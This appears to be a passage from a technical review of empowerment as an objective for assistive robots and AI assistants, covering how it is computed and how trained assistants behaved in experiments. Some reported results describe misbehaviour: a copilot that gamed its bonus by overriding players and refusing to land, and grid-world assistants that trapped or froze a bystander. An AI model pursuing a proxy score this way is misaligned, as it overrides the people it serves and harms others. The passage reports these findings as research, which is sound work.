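When there are finitely many action sequences and outcomes, the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm can approximate the capacity to any desired precision. Richard Blahut and Suguru Arimoto discovered it independently in 1972. It requires the whole channel, meaning the probability p(s′ | a) of every outcome s′ after every action sequence a. The steps below follow Salge and colleagues and use base-2 logarithms.

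1. Give every action sequence the same probability p(a).
2. Work out how likely each outcome is overall: p(s′) = Σ over a of p(a) p(s′ | a).
3. For each sequence, compute d(a) = Σ over s′ of p(s′ | a) log2 [p(s′ | a) / p(s′)]. This is large when the sequence has unusual results.
4. Take the average, Σ over a of p(a) d(a), as the current estimate of the capacity.
5. Multiply each p(a) by 2 to the power d(a), then rescale the results to add up to one.
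6. Go back to step 2, and stop when the estimate hardly changes.

In the sticky door example, "stay" leaves the door shut and "push" opens it half the time. If the two actions are equally likely, the door ends up shut with probability 0.75 and open with probability 0.25. For "stay", d is log2(1/0.75) = 0.415 bits. For "push", it is 0.5 log2(0.5/0.75) + 0.5 log2(0.5/0.25) = 0.208 bits. The average, 0.311 bits, is the first estimate. Step 5 then gives "stay" a weight of 0.5 × 1.333 = 0.667 and "push" a weight of 0.5 × 1.155 = 0.577. After rescaling, the probability of "push" is 0.577/1.244 = 0.464.

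| Pass | Probability of "push" | d("stay") | d("push") | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.415 | 0.208 | 0.311 bits |
| 2 | 0.464 | 0.381 | 0.244 | 0.317 bits |
| 3 | 0.441 | 0.359 | 0.271 | 0.320 bits |
| Limit | 0.400 | 0.322 | 0.322 | 0.322 bits |

At the limit both actions have the same d, so step 5 no longer changes anything. The table also gives bounds on the remaining error, because the capacity always lies between the estimate and the largest d. After the first pass the capacity must be between 0.311 and 0.415 bits, and after the third between 0.320 and 0.359. Stopping when this gap is small enough is safer than stopping when the estimate barely changes, since a slow calculation can barely change from one pass to the next while still far from the capacity.

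The starting probabilities can be unequal, but none can be zero. Step 5 only multiplies these probabilities, so a sequence that starts at zero stays at zero, however useful it is.

The algorithm's answer is only as accurate as the channel it starts from. Salge and colleagues say that a designer can estimate the channel from recorded actions and outcomes, as long as nothing else caused both and the outcomes did not influence the actions. Recordings of someone who takes an umbrella whenever rain is on the way don't meet these conditions.

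The other limitation is the amount of computation required. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference*, a 2026 paper that computes empowerment this way to compare it with other drives, notes that each state has to be solved separately. Knowing the score in one cell doesn't help compute the score in a neighboring cell, so the computer has to go through the whole list of action sequences again.

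### Counting and pruning

In a deterministic world, the designer can ignore probabilities and count end states. If there are too many action sequences to try, the designer can sample them at random, as Du and colleagues did with 1,000 sequences in their grid experiment.

A random sample of action sequences tends to miss outcomes that few sequences reach. On an open grid with five actions and a horizon of 10, there are about 9.8 million sequences and 221 reachable cells. A thousand random sequences reach only about 104 of those cells on average, so the estimate is 6.7 bits instead of 7.8. Random steps tend to cancel out, so the sampled endpoints cluster near the start. Only one sequence leads to the cell ten steps straight ahead, and a sample of 1,000 has about one chance in ten thousand of including it. A robot that relies on such a count will undervalue clearing a long corridor.

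The count can also be too high in a world with chance events. It gives 1 bit for the sticky door because both end states can occur, but the capacity is 0.322 bits. If the outcomes include the position of a cat that wanders among five cushions regardless of what the person does, the cat's position can add 2.32 bits to the count.

Pruning is a more systematic way to save work. In 2011, Anthony and colleagues proposed keeping only the sequences with the most distinct results and building longer sequences from those. On the open grid, the 25 two-step sequences reach 13 cells, so one sequence per cell is enough. Adding a third step to each gives 65 sequences instead of 125, and they still reach every cell within three steps. Repeating this up to a horizon of 10 takes 3,350 extensions in total and finds all 221 reachable cells.

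Pruning loses nothing here because the person's position is the whole state. But suppose one of two routes to the same cell picks up the key to a door. If the designer compares sequences by position alone, the two look the same, and the computer may drop the one with the key. None of the longer sequences will then unlock the door. Pruning should therefore compare everything that could matter later, even if the final score counts only position. A fixed limit on the number of sequences causes a similar loss when there are more distinct results than the limit allows.

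### Continuous movement

A wheelchair can stop anywhere, so counting the positions it can reach is meaningless. Salge and colleagues show that if a person could choose any real number as an action and observe the result without noise, the capacity would be infinite, because a single real number can hold unlimited information. The designer therefore has to decide how close two outcomes can be before they count as the same.

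The crude way to handle a continuous range is to divide it into bins. Salge and colleagues give an example in which the bins create a false difference in influence. Suppose an agent on a line can move 0.2 to either side or stay put, and the designer rounds its position to the nearest whole number. At 1.0 all three results round to 1, so the agent has 0 bits. At 1.5 it can end up in either of two bins and has 1 bit, although the line is the same at both points. A robot maximising this score would move people to the boundaries between bins. If the bins are very narrow and there are few samples, each action sequence seems to have its own outcome, so the score is at its maximum everywhere.

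The alternative is to assume some noise. Jung, Polani and Stone kept a finite set of action sequences, drew sample outcomes for each, and calculated how likely every other sequence was to have produced them. These likelihoods can replace the exact sums in the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm. The method has no bin boundaries, but Salge and colleagues judged it too slow to run on a robot.

Shah and colleagues use a faster method, a Gaussian formula that treats the world as linear. They simulate what happens if nobody acts, then calculate how much a small change in each action would move the final state. A standard matrix calculation, the singular value decomposition, separates the result into independent channels. If channel i multiplies an action by σ_i and adds noise of variance N_i, its capacity is ½ log2(1 + σ_i² P_i / N_i), where P_i is the variance of the actions allocated to it.

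The P_i must add up to the power limit P, and water-filling finds the best division. It works like pouring an amount P of water into a tank whose floor has height N_i/σ_i² at channel i. The depth of the water at channel i is that channel's share, P_i.

For the wheelchair and the desk toy, the effects were 1 and 2 and the noise was 1, so the floor heights are 1 and 0.25. With a total power of 3, the water rises to 2.125. The wheelchair gets 1.125 and contributes 0.54 bits, and the toy gets 1.875 and contributes 1.54, which add up to the 2.09 bits of the earlier example. If the designer lowers the total to 0.5, the water reaches only 0.75, which is below the wheelchair's floor height. The score is then 0.79 bits, all from the toy, and a robot could jam the wheelchair without lowering the score. In this example, the power limit decides whether the wheelchair affects the score. Salge and colleagues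 admit that they chose this form of limit because it makes the problem tractable, and they expect other limits to suit real robots better.

The linear approximation is also inaccurate around doors and walls. Small pushes don't move a heavy door, so the calculation shows the person having no influence over what lies behind it, even if a firm push would open it. Small movements also don't reach a wall two metres from the wheelchair, so the calculation treats the wheelchair as able to pass through the wall.

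*A Unified Framework for Empowerment and Predictive Control* (2026) might help with the door, because it also searches over the average action around which it makes the approximation. It could therefore find the firm push and measure the influence available around it. It then uses the same actions to control the agent. This suits a machine that maximises its own empowerment, but an assistant shouldn't treat those actions as a forecast of what the person will do.

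Neural networks can replace the linear model. *Efficient Empowerment* (Karl, Bayer and van der Smagt, 2015) uses a network to set the centre and width of a bell curve for each action's results, and describes the overall spread of outcomes with another bell curve. This makes the calculation fast, and it found the upright position of a simulated pendulum. But one bell curve describes two separate destinations badly. If a person can go only to −10 or to 10, with noise of variance 1, a single curve over both has a variance of 101 and gives a score of ½ log2 101 = 3.33 bits, although the true score for two destinations can never exceed 1 bit.

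### The variance of end points

Du and colleagues needed a score fast enough to compute while a person was at the controls, so they used a simpler substitute than any of these. They simulate a few random action sequences and take the variance of the end points.

The Gaussian formula shows when this works. For a single channel, let V be the total variance of the end points and N the part due to noise. The capacity is ½ log2(V/N). If N is the same in every state, the state with the larger V also has the larger capacity, so the robot can just compare variances. Du and colleagues assume homogeneous noise and a high signal-to-noise ratio, meaning that the noise is the same in every state and low enough that most of the spread comes from the actions. They compared the substitute with the known empowerment of a pendulum, and both were highest in the upright position.

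When the assumption fails, or when the end points don't form anything like a bell curve, the ranking can be badly wrong.

| End points, all equally likely | Variance | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| −10 or 10, as the person chooses | 100 | 1 bit |
| Any whole number from −5 to 5, as the person chooses | 10 | 3.46 bits |
| −10 or 10, by chance, whatever the person does | 100 | 0 bits |

A robot that maximises variance would offer the person a choice of two distant places over a choice of eleven nearby ones. It would score a coin toss that sends them to one of the distant places just as highly as the choice between them. In the flying task, the same error would favour gusty air over calm air. Du and colleagues acknowledge that their substitute is sensitive to noise that differs between states.

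Variance also has the wrong scale. If every distance doubles while the noise stays the same, the Gaussian formula adds about 1 bit, while the variance rises by 3 if it started at 1 and by 300 if it started at 100. This makes variance hard to weigh against the robot's other rewards. For the software copilot, Du and colleagues tried weights from 0.00001 to 10 before settling on 0.001. Ten simulated flights per state also give only a rough estimate, since with ten samples from a bell curve, the typical error in the variance is nearly half its true value.

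An obvious fix is to divide the spread by the noise before taking the logarithm. *VIScore* (2026) does this to measure how well learned models of the world support planning. It varies a recorded action 64 times, measures the spread of the predicted results, and divides it by the size of the model's prediction errors, so a large spread in a direction the model predicts poorly counts for little. This assumes that the model's errors many steps ahead lie in the same directions as its errors one step ahead. The paper lists this untested assumption as a limitation.

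### Working back from the result to the action

Mutual information is symmetric, so one can also ask how well the result reveals the action. Mohamed and Rezende used this in 2015 to train neural networks to estimate empowerment. A network receives the states before and after an action, and returns a probability q(a | s, s′) for each action that might have caused the change. For any such network,

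I(A ; S′ | s) ≥ H(A | s) + the average of log2 q(a | s, s′).

The right-hand side can't exceed the true information, so this is a variational lower bound. For the sticky door, suppose "push" has its best probability, 0.4, so that H(A | s) is 0.971 bits. A perfect network gives "push" a probability of 1 if the door is open and 0.25 if it is shut. The average logarithm is then −0.649, and the bound equals the capacity, 0.322 bits. If a badly trained network gives "push" a probability of 0.5 when the door is shut, the average is −0.8 and the bound drops to 0.171 bits, even though the door and the person haven't changed.

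*Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives two reasons why the bound can fall short of the capacity. The network may predict actions badly, or the actions may not follow the distribution that achieves the capacity. Training has to improve both the predictions and the action distribution. The paper argues for predicting the action rather than the next state, because fewer answers are possible. In its grid world, only one action leads from a cell to a given neighbour, while an agent in the centre could move to any of four cells.

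Underestimating empowerment is usually safer than overestimating it, but not if the size of the error varies. A robot could then raise the estimate by making the person's actions easier to recognise, without giving the person any more influence. The method also needs someone to carry out actions as often as the probing distribution specifies. A simulated agent can do that, but a person would have to act at set frequencies for the robot's benefit, for example by pushing doors two times in five.

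### Learning from the person's own behaviour

Myers and colleagues avoid this problem by estimating effective empowerment, which depends only on what the person already does. Their algorithm, Empowerment via Successor Representations (ESR), trains three neural networks, each of which turns its input into a list of numbers called a representation:

- φ(s, a_R, a_H) represents the present state together with the robot's action and the person's action.
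- φ′(s, a_R) represents the present state and the robot's action, leaving out the person's.
- ψ(s⁺) represents a later state.

The networks learn by matching. Take a batch of moments from recorded interaction, and pair each with a state that came later in the same recording. The inner product of two representations, which multiplies them number by number and adds up the results, serves as a matching score. If x_i is the representation of moment i and y_j that of later state j, training increases the sum over i of

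log [exp(x_i · y_i) / Σ over j of exp(x_i · y_j)] + log [exp(x_i · y_i) / Σ over j of exp(x_j · y_i)].

This is a contrastive loss. The first term improves when moment i matches its own future better than it matches the other futures in the batch, and the second improves when that future matches moment i better than it matches the other moments. The algorithm computes this loss once with φ and once with φ′.

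If training succeeds, the scores settle at log-ratios of probabilities:

φ(s, a_R, a_H) · ψ(s⁺) = log [P(s⁺ | s, a_R, a_H) / P(s⁺)] − log C1,

φ′(s, a_R) · ψ(s⁺) = log [P(s⁺ | s, a_R) / P(s⁺)] − log C2,

where C1 and C2 are constants. Subtracting the second line from the first removes P(s⁺), the overall frequency of the later state. If we leave the robot's action out of the notation, what remains is

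log [P(s⁺ | s, a_H) / P(s⁺ | s)] + log (C2/C1).

The average of the first term is the mutual information between the person's action and the later state. The networks only have to match each moment with its future, not predict what a future kitchen looks like. Myers and colleagues chose this method because predicting whole states becomes hard in complicated worlds.

The robot receives the difference, (φ − φ′) · ψ(s⁺), as its reward for reinforcement learning. The algorithm repeatedly records the person and the robot together, updates the three networks, and updates the robot's policy. A single reward can be misleading, because only the average measures the person's influence. For example, when someone who nearly always uses the front door goes out at the back, the robot gets an unusually large reward, though the person has no more influence than before. Myers and colleagues also derived a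 formula that removes the randomness in individual rewards by assuming that the representations of later states follow a bell curve, but it worked less well.

They say that the constants don't matter, because adding the same amount to every reward leaves the best policy unchanged. This is true if the interaction never ends or always has the same length. If it ends when the person reaches their goal, adding a positive constant rewards the robot for delaying that moment, and adding a negative one rewards it for hurrying.

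In an appendix, Myers and colleagues test leaving the robot's action out of the networks, which would fit the definition of effective empowerment more closely. The robot learned noticeably worse, especially with many blocks on the grid. They suspect that knowing the robot's action makes the true future easier to pick out.

ESR needs no model of the world or list of goals, but it must observe the person's actions, which a robot often can't do reliably. The robot also has to learn by trial and error while the person is there. Above all, ESR estimates effective empowerment rather than channel capacity, so options the person never uses add nothing to the score.

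### Capacity from recordings

In *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration*, Garg, Myers and colleagues (2026) try to recover the maximum from recordings alone. They warn that an estimate based on current behaviour can be a very weak bound on it. Their method models an agent with 50 numbered skills, each a different way of behaving, and measures how well a later state reveals which skill the agent was using. Its estimate cannot exceed log2 50, or 5.64 bits.

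The method doesn't require anyone to carry out the skills. One network learns where each skill would lead by combining single recorded steps, because the futures reachable from one state are largely those reachable from the next. At the same time, the method adjusts the skills to make their futures easier to tell apart, with a penalty for straying from the actions in the recordings. It also adds a little noise to the actions, because otherwise two skills whose paths never touch would count as fully distinct even if the paths were extremely close together, which is the same problem of infinite precision as before.

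The resulting maps look sensible. In a maze, the score is highest where corridors meet and low in dead ends. In another maze, one-way teleporters send the agent to a random exit, and the score drops sharply at their entrances. This is encouraging because the variance of end points would probably be high there. Four older estimators did worse on the same kind of recordings. One gave its maximum value almost everywhere, another was virtually unbounded, and the best was noisy and showed only the coarser trends. But Garg and colleagues judged the maps by eye, since nobody can calculate the true values in these worlds, and each map concerns a single agent.

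The assisting robot's behaviour is part of the person's channel, so recordings made before a change in the robot's policy describe the old channel. The designer would have to record the robot's actions too and recalculate the score whenever its policy changed. Even then, the method could provide little information about a cupboard that nobody has ever opened.

*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for the score directly, giving it the definition and a list of things to consider. The answers were systematically too high, though Gemini 2.5 Flash is now an old model.

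### Predictable text

For writing assistants, *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) estimates empowerment from the predictability of text. The person's next piece of text can't carry more information about the future than its own entropy, so text that a language model can easily predict must have low effective empowerment. Ellis and colleagues take existing programs, stop at a random point, and find the longest continuation whose probability under the model stays above a threshold. They then train the assistant to supply that continuation and leave the next, less predictable choice to the person. The threshold was about 80 per cent in tests with a simulated programmer and about 6 per cent in their study with people. The estimate is rough, because it infers an average from a single text and gives only an approximate upper bound. For example, a programmer's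 choice between two names for a variable may be hard to predict but make no difference to what the program does.

### The methods compared

| Method | What it needs | What it returns | How it errs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blahut-Arimoto | The probability of every outcome after every action sequence | Capacity, as accurately as desired | Inherits errors in the model; too slow at long horizons |
| Counting sampled end states | A simulator of a deterministic world | Logarithm of the number of outcomes found | Too low with few samples, too high when chance affects outcomes |
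| Pruning | A simulator and a test for which sequences are alike | Capacity using the sequences kept | Too low if a discarded sequence would have mattered later |
| Gaussian channel with water-filling | A smooth model, a noise level and a power limit | Approximate capacity | Misjudges doors and walls; can ignore weak channels |
| Variance of end points | A simulator | A spread, not a number of bits | Favours distance and noise over choice |
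| Variational bound | Many trials with varied actions | A lower bound on capacity | Too low if the network or the choice of actions is poor |
| ESR | The person's and robot's actions, and later states | Effective empowerment, plus a constant | Gives no credit for options the person never uses |
| Skills learned from recordings | Recorded states and actions | An estimate of capacity, up to a ceiling | Accuracy unknown; little to say about unrecorded actions |
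| Text likelihood | The person's text and a language model | A rough upper bound on effective empowerment | Counts unpredictable choices that have no consequences |

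## What assistants trained on the objective did

In 2020 Du and colleagues tested an assistant that tries to increase a person's empowerment, both in a grid with a simulated person and in a flying game with real players. As far as they knew, nobody had successfully used the idea to assist real people before.

### Freeing a trapped person

In the grid, a simulated person walks straight towards a goal but can't move the blocks in the way. The robot can move any block to an adjacent free space. It sees the person and the blocks but not the goal. The person started either in the centre with a block on each side or in a corner behind two blocks, and Du and colleagues ran 100 trials with random goals from each position. A trial failed if the person had not reached the goal after 1,000 steps.

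| What the robot goes by | From the centre: success (average steps) | From a corner: success (average steps) |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the goal | 100% (1.91) | 100% (4.10) |
| Infers it from two candidates, one of them right | 100% (2.57) | 100% (4.35) |
| Infers it from two candidates, both wrong | 55% (3.30) | 92% (4.51) |
| Infers it from a list of every space | 50% (2.27) | 90% (4.35) |
| Empowerment | 100% (4.80) | 100% (5.24) |
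| Variance of end points | 100% (6.71) | 99% (8.79) |

The averages leave out failed trials, so the 2.27 steps for the longest list describe only the half of the trials that worked.

Goal inference failed when the robot was mistaken or unsure and put a block on top of the true goal. The person then walked up to the block and waited. Waiting gave the robot no new evidence about the goal, so neither moved again. A robot that maximises empowerment has a reason to move that block, because the block keeps the person from using a cell right next to them. Du and colleagues therefore suggest combining goal inference with empowerment.

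When the candidate list was short and correct, goal inference was better. The person arrived in about half as many steps from the centre and about a sixth fewer from a corner. The experiment suits the empowerment score unusually well because every person starts out trapped, and a logarithmic score gives the most weight to someone's first few options. Du and colleagues reasonably chose these starts because they thought assistance mattered most there, but the results provide little evidence about helping someone who can already move around.

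### A copilot for a lunar lander

In the flying game, the player fires a main thruster and two side thrusters to land a craft between two flags. Beginners mostly crash. A software copilot sees the craft's state and the player's last 20 commands, but not the flags, and can replace a command with its own.

Du and colleagues rewarded one copilot for landing at the right site. They gave another the same reward plus a small empowerment bonus, 0.001 times the variance of the craft's end points. The study therefore tests what the bonus adds to an ordinary reward, rather than empowerment as the whole objective.

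With simulated pilots, the benefit of the bonus depended on the kind of mistake the pilot made. A pilot that chose a wrong command three times in ten landed 11.6 per cent of the time alone, 8.5 per cent with the ordinary copilot and 30.7 per cent with the copilot that had the bonus. For a pilot that kept repeating its previous command, the bonus made no real difference (38.4 per cent without it and 37.3 per cent with it).

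Twenty people then played 25 practice rounds and 50 rounds with each copilot. Du and colleagues varied the order of the copilots and did not tell players how they differed. The average landing rate was 17 per cent with the ordinary copilot and 33 per cent with the bonus, a difference that chance is very unlikely to explain (p < 0.0001).

The survey results are weaker. Players rated seven statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The last column gives p-values adjusted for testing seven statements at once, and a value below 0.05 counts as significant.

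| Statement | With bonus | Without | Corrected p |
|---|---|---|---|
| The copilot made parts of the task easier | 6.4 | 5.55 | 0.007 |
| Its assistance increased my performance | 6.4 | 5.6 | 0.21 |
| I had sufficient control over the lander | 4.7 | 3.6 | 0.175 |
| It often overrode useful controls | 4.5 | 5.35 | 0.371 |
| It improved over time | 6.25 | 5.75 | 0.672 |
| It provided too much assistance | 3.15 | 3.95 | 0.84 |
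| It did not provide enough assistance | 3.0 | 3.45 | 0.98 |

Only the first difference is significant after the correction. The difference on the statement about control, which comes closest to what the objective is meant to increase, is not significant. With only twenty people, the study could easily have missed a real gain. When Du and colleagues asked players directly whether they preferred the copilot with the bonus, the most common answer was 7, but the average was only 4.9.

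Players said the copilot with the bonus kept the craft steadier but left them less control over the side thrusters, which may explain how they landed more often while steering less. This is consistent with the bonus, which doesn't depend on who is steering.

*The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy* (2025) reports a similar tension with a robot that was not trained on empowerment. More assistance could reduce people's feeling of being in control of the robot, so the best level for the task might not be the one they would prefer. The participants are not representative of disabled people who use assistive devices, but this result is a good reason not to treat a landing rate as a measure of control.

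### The copilot that would not land

When Du and colleagues gave the bonus too much weight, the copilot overrode the player and hovered. At its worst, it prevented landing altogether.

As an invented example, suppose landing earns 100 points once, and a hovering craft has a variance of 50 at each of the game's 1,000 steps. If the variance is given a weight of 0.001, hovering to the end earns 50 points, so landing is better. With a weight of 0.01, hovering earns 500 points and is better than landing. The weight at which the copilot stops landing depends on how long the game lasts, and a household robot's work has no fixed end.

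A better definition would fix only one of the two faults here, which is that the copilot could override the player without losing any of the bonus. If the channel ran from the player's commands through the copilot's policy, a copilot that ignored every command would leave the player with 0 bits of empowerment.

An assistant rewarded for channel capacity instead of variance would still be reluctant to land, because landing reduces both. When an assistant is rewarded at every step for the options a person has, it gets more reward if the person delays using them up. Du and colleagues avoided this problem by giving empowerment a small weight and rewarding landings separately, which required knowing that players wanted to land.

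### More blocks and a kitchen

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* repeated the grid test with more blocks. With two blocks, ESR, the method that learns effective empowerment from recorded interaction, improved more slowly than Du and colleagues' method but eventually did about as well. With five, seven and ten blocks, ESR did much better, while Du and colleagues' method did worse than a robot moving at random.

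Myers and colleagues then tested ESR in Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen. A program trained to imitate human play acted as the human cook, and the assistant moved ingredients and dishes. The researchers compared ESR with an assistant that inferred the cook's reward, with Du and colleagues' method, and with random actions in three kitchen layouts.

| Kitchen | ESR | Reward inference | Du and colleagues' method | Random actions |
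|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |

In the Cramped Room, two of the trained assistants scored far below an assistant that acted at random. A random assistant sometimes does something useful by accident and rarely stays in the way for long. To do much worse, an assistant has to obstruct its partner, which it could do in this narrow kitchen by standing in the wrong place.

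Beating these two assistants is therefore weak evidence for ESR. Random actions are a fairer comparison, and ESR beat them by 32 per cent in the Cramped Room, 21 per cent in Asymmetric Advantages and 40 per cent in the Coordination Ring, where all the scores were low. This is a real improvement, but it doesn't show that empowerment is a better basis for assistance than goals, because a reward-inferring assistant that does worse than chance is a poor example of that approach. The table also has no score for an assistant that knows the recipe, so it's hard to tell how much room for improvement remains.

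In one Coordination Ring episode, an assistant trained on effective empowerment waited for the human cook to put an onion in an empty pot, then added another to the same pot. A second pot was nearly full, and filling it might well have produced a meal sooner. Myers and colleagues interpret this as following the human's lead. Effective empowerment encourages this behavior because the cook's choice of pot matters more when the assistant's next action depends on it.

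Myers and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test ESR with real people, who may behave differently from the simulated cook. This matters more for ESR than for a method that computes capacity, because ESR calculates effective empowerment from the partner's actual habits. The simulated cook, a program trained once on recorded play, keeps the same habits whatever the assistant does, but a person might start avoiding the assistant or leave the onions to it.

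### The person the score leaves out

All these experiments have one person and one assistant. *When Empowerment Disempowers* (Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025), later retitled *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, adds a bystander. In its grid worlds, the assistant tries to empower one person, the user. The user and the bystander each earn a reward for reaching a star, in some grids after touching a key. They can stand on the star at the same time, so both can earn the reward. But people cannot walk through each other, and some passages are only one cell wide.

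The assistant had different abilities in each of four grids. In one it walked around, pushing and pulling boxes. In another it could only push. In a third it had no body and could shift any box, and in the last it could also freeze the bystander for four steps. Yang and colleagues trained assistants on four scores: an estimate of empowerment, the variance of end points, the number of places the user could reach, and the entropy of those places. They counted the bystander as disempowered if their estimated empowerment was lower than with an assistant that acted at random. They also tracked the rewards of both the user and the bystander.

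The bystander ended up worse off in all four grids under all four scores. In the push-and-pull grid, the assistant freed the user by pushing a box into a hallway, which trapped the bystander. It could have helped the user just as much by stepping aside. It could also have pulled the box back afterwards, but it had no reason to, because its score did not count the bystander's options.

The assistant that could freeze people learned to do so more often as training went on, although nobody rewarded it for harming the bystander. It probably learned this because a moving bystander can get in the user's way and makes the results of the user's actions less certain.

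How often this happens depends heavily on the layout. The assistant disempowered the bystander in 106 of 110 versions of the push-and-pull grid, but those versions differed only in where the key and the goals were. The assistant couldn't see the goals, so it had much the same reason to block the hallway in nearly every version. The four exceptions all had the goal in the hallway.

The revised study gives a better idea of how often assistants disempower a bystander. Yang and colleagues report that this happened in 27 to 56 per cent of environments with the empowerment objective, depending on the condition, and in 49 to 96 per cent with goal inference. The problem therefore isn't peculiar to empowerment, and on these figures an assistant that pursues one person's goal can be worse for a bystander than one that empowers that person.

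Even the lower range isn't an estimate of how often a robot would harm bystanders in a real home. The procedure that generates random layouts puts boxes around the user and keeps the remaining boxes off the bystander's path, so the user starts with much to gain and the bystander with much to lose.

### What the bystander study computed

Yang and colleagues describe their score as an approximation of effective empowerment. They assume that the user chooses every action with equal probability, because the assistant doesn't know the user's actual policy. They call the score a lower bound, which is wrong because someone with settled habits can have less effective empowerment than someone who acts at random.

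Their score is a lower bound on channel capacity, because capacity is the maximum over all ways of choosing actions, including choosing them at random. The score doesn't depend on the user's habits, so in this respect it is closer to capacity than to the quantity that Myers and colleagues maximise.

The algorithm in the appendix to the revised study is narrower again. It sets only the person's first move, then has everyone move at random until the third step. It measures how much the person's final position reveals about that first move. On an open grid with five possible moves, three ways of scoring the same position give very different results:

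- channel capacity over three steps is log2 25, or 4.64 bits
- the mutual information for a random sequence of three moves is 4.25 bits
- the algorithm's score is 0.71 bits, because two random moves blur the effect of the first.

The algorithm also assumes that the assistant moves at random after the current step. Suppose an assistant blocks a hallway but always clears it when the bystander comes near. The bystander loses little, but the score is computed as if the hallway stays blocked unless a random move clears it.

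This might have undermined the whole result if the estimated empowerment were the only evidence, but the bystander's reward also fell. The simulated people took the shortest path to their goals, so the lower reward means the bystander actually reached the star less often.

### Whose empowerment to maximise

Yang and colleagues tried to prevent the bystander's disempowerment by having the assistant maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's scores. In the 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, the new one increased the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent and made no significant difference in the rest. The user's reward fell significantly. In the one layout where they report the comparison, both people still did better than with a random assistant.

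The sum changes the robot's choice, but it protects the bystander only some of the time. In one example, a box traps the user, and the robot can push the box into the bystander's hallway or into a corner.

| What the robot does | User | Bystander | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the box | 0 bits | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| Pushes it into the hallway | 3 bits | 0 bits | 3 bits |
| Pushes it into the corner | 2 bits | 2 bits | 4 bits |

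A robot that maximises only the user's empowerment blocks the hallway. One that maximises the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment uses the corner, which leaves the user with 2 bits instead of 3. But if the corner is full, this robot also blocks the hallway, because the user gains 3 bits and the bystander loses only 2.

A designer could instead have the robot maximise the user's score as long as nobody else ends up worse off than if the robot had done nothing. With the corner full, this rule would leave the user trapped. Yang and colleagues did not test it, but they warn that limits on side effects may prevent harm only by keeping the robot from helping.

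They call their sum "joint empowerment" and credit it to van der Heiden and colleagues' *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Social Empowerment for Coordination and Communication* (2020). That paper uses the name for a different quantity, the capacity of one channel whose input is everyone's actions together, which treats the group as a single agent. If the only thing anyone can affect is a lamp with two settings, joint capacity is 1 bit whether the user controls the lamp, the bystander does, or they share it. This measure could suit a team with a common task, but it would be a bad way to protect a bystander because it doesn't depend on who has control.

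An assistant that considers only the user's empowerment may not serve even the user. Yang and colleagues quote Henry Evans, a quadriplegic man who uses and studies assistive robots, as saying that a patient won't use a device regularly unless "it makes the caregiver's life a lot easier". By that reasoning, a robot that leaves boxes in the caregiver's way would soon go unused.

Myers and colleagues point out that their method is easy to aim at one chosen person and that power has historically been unequally distributed, so designers should take care over whom they pick. They add that reversing the objective's sign would produce an "assistant" that minimises someone's empowerment, which somebody might use against political opponents.

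Someone has to decide which people to include and how much one may lose for another's benefit, because the empowerment objective doesn't specify either. Heitzig and Potham face the same decision when they add up power across many people. For a robot in a shared home, counting only the owner seems the least defensible choice, because the assistant could often have avoided the harm in these experiments with little or no loss to the user.

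### Tests with people since 2025

In the most direct recent test with real users, Ellis and colleagues trained a coding assistant to complete only the predictable part of a program and then stop. Eighteen programmers each tried one of two problems without help, then tried the same problem again with this assistant and with an untrained one whose suggestions had a length limit. Neither the participants nor the researcher knew which assistant was which.

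Fourteen of the 18 participants said they would rather use the trained assistant (p = 0.015). Eleven found its suggestions more relevant, but that result could easily be chance (p = 0.24). Participants accepted 8.08 per cent of its suggestions, compared with 6.18 per cent of the other assistant's. They also deleted fewer characters afterwards per accepted suggestion (9.56 against 12.91).

The trained assistant had a higher acceptance rate but made fewer suggestions, about 208 per person compared with 333 for the other assistant, so people accepted roughly 17 of its suggestions and 21 of the other's. Its suggestions were also about half as long. People evidently liked an assistant that interrupted less and stopped when it was unsure. An engineer could have arrived at a rule of interrupting less and stopping when unsure without thinking about empowerment, so the study is better evidence for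 the rule than for the theory behind it. The results for people don't include whether they solved more problems.

The same paper reports a simulation in which a language model played the programmer, working with an assistant trained by the same method. The assistant raised the success rate on 554 problems to 17.6 per cent, compared with 7.0 per cent for the best alternative. The simulated programmer accepted 67 per cent of the assistant's suggestions, about eight times the rate for real people. Part of the gap is because it saw shorter, safer suggestions and was told to accept anything that helped and didn't introduce an error. Even so, the high acceptance rate makes the simulation a poor guide to how much people would benefit.

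People's preference for an assistant is also an unreliable sign that it leaves them in control. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) studied real conversations with AI assistants and found that users gave higher approval ratings to interactions with more potential to disempower them. Ellis and colleagues' assistant leaves decisions to the programmer, so there's no particular reason to think it disempowers people, but a survey that asks only which assistant they like can't rule that out.

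Goal inference has improved since Du and colleagues' comparison. Fu and colleagues tested their goal-inferring system with 12 people and a real robot arm. It reduced the time people spent steering, and participants found it roughly as intuitive as direct control. Nobody appears to have compared an empowerment-trained robot with a system like this.

Several more basic tests also seem to be missing as of late 2026. No published trial has had real people work with an assistant trained to maximise their channel capacity, or with one trained by ESR. Du and colleagues' players used a copilot trained partly on the variance of end points, and Ellis and colleagues' programmers used one trained on predictable text. The bystanders were all simulated. No one has followed people who live with such an assistant for weeks, or tested one with disabled users, who have the most to gain from it.

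## Checking whether a higher score helps the person reach their goals

Experiments show whether an assistant helped in the few worlds where somebody tried it. A theorem linking the score to what people want could cover many more. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* contains one, which Myers and colleagues believe is the first formal link between maximising empowerment and maximising a person's reward:

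√E ≤ (β/e) J.

Here E is effective empowerment added up over time, J is the reward the person collects on average, and e is about 2.718. β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. In the model, the person takes an action with probability proportional to exp(βQ), where Q is the total reward they can expect after taking it. If they are choosing between two actions whose Q values differ by 1, they take the better one 73 per cent of the time when β is 1 and 99 per cent when β is 5.

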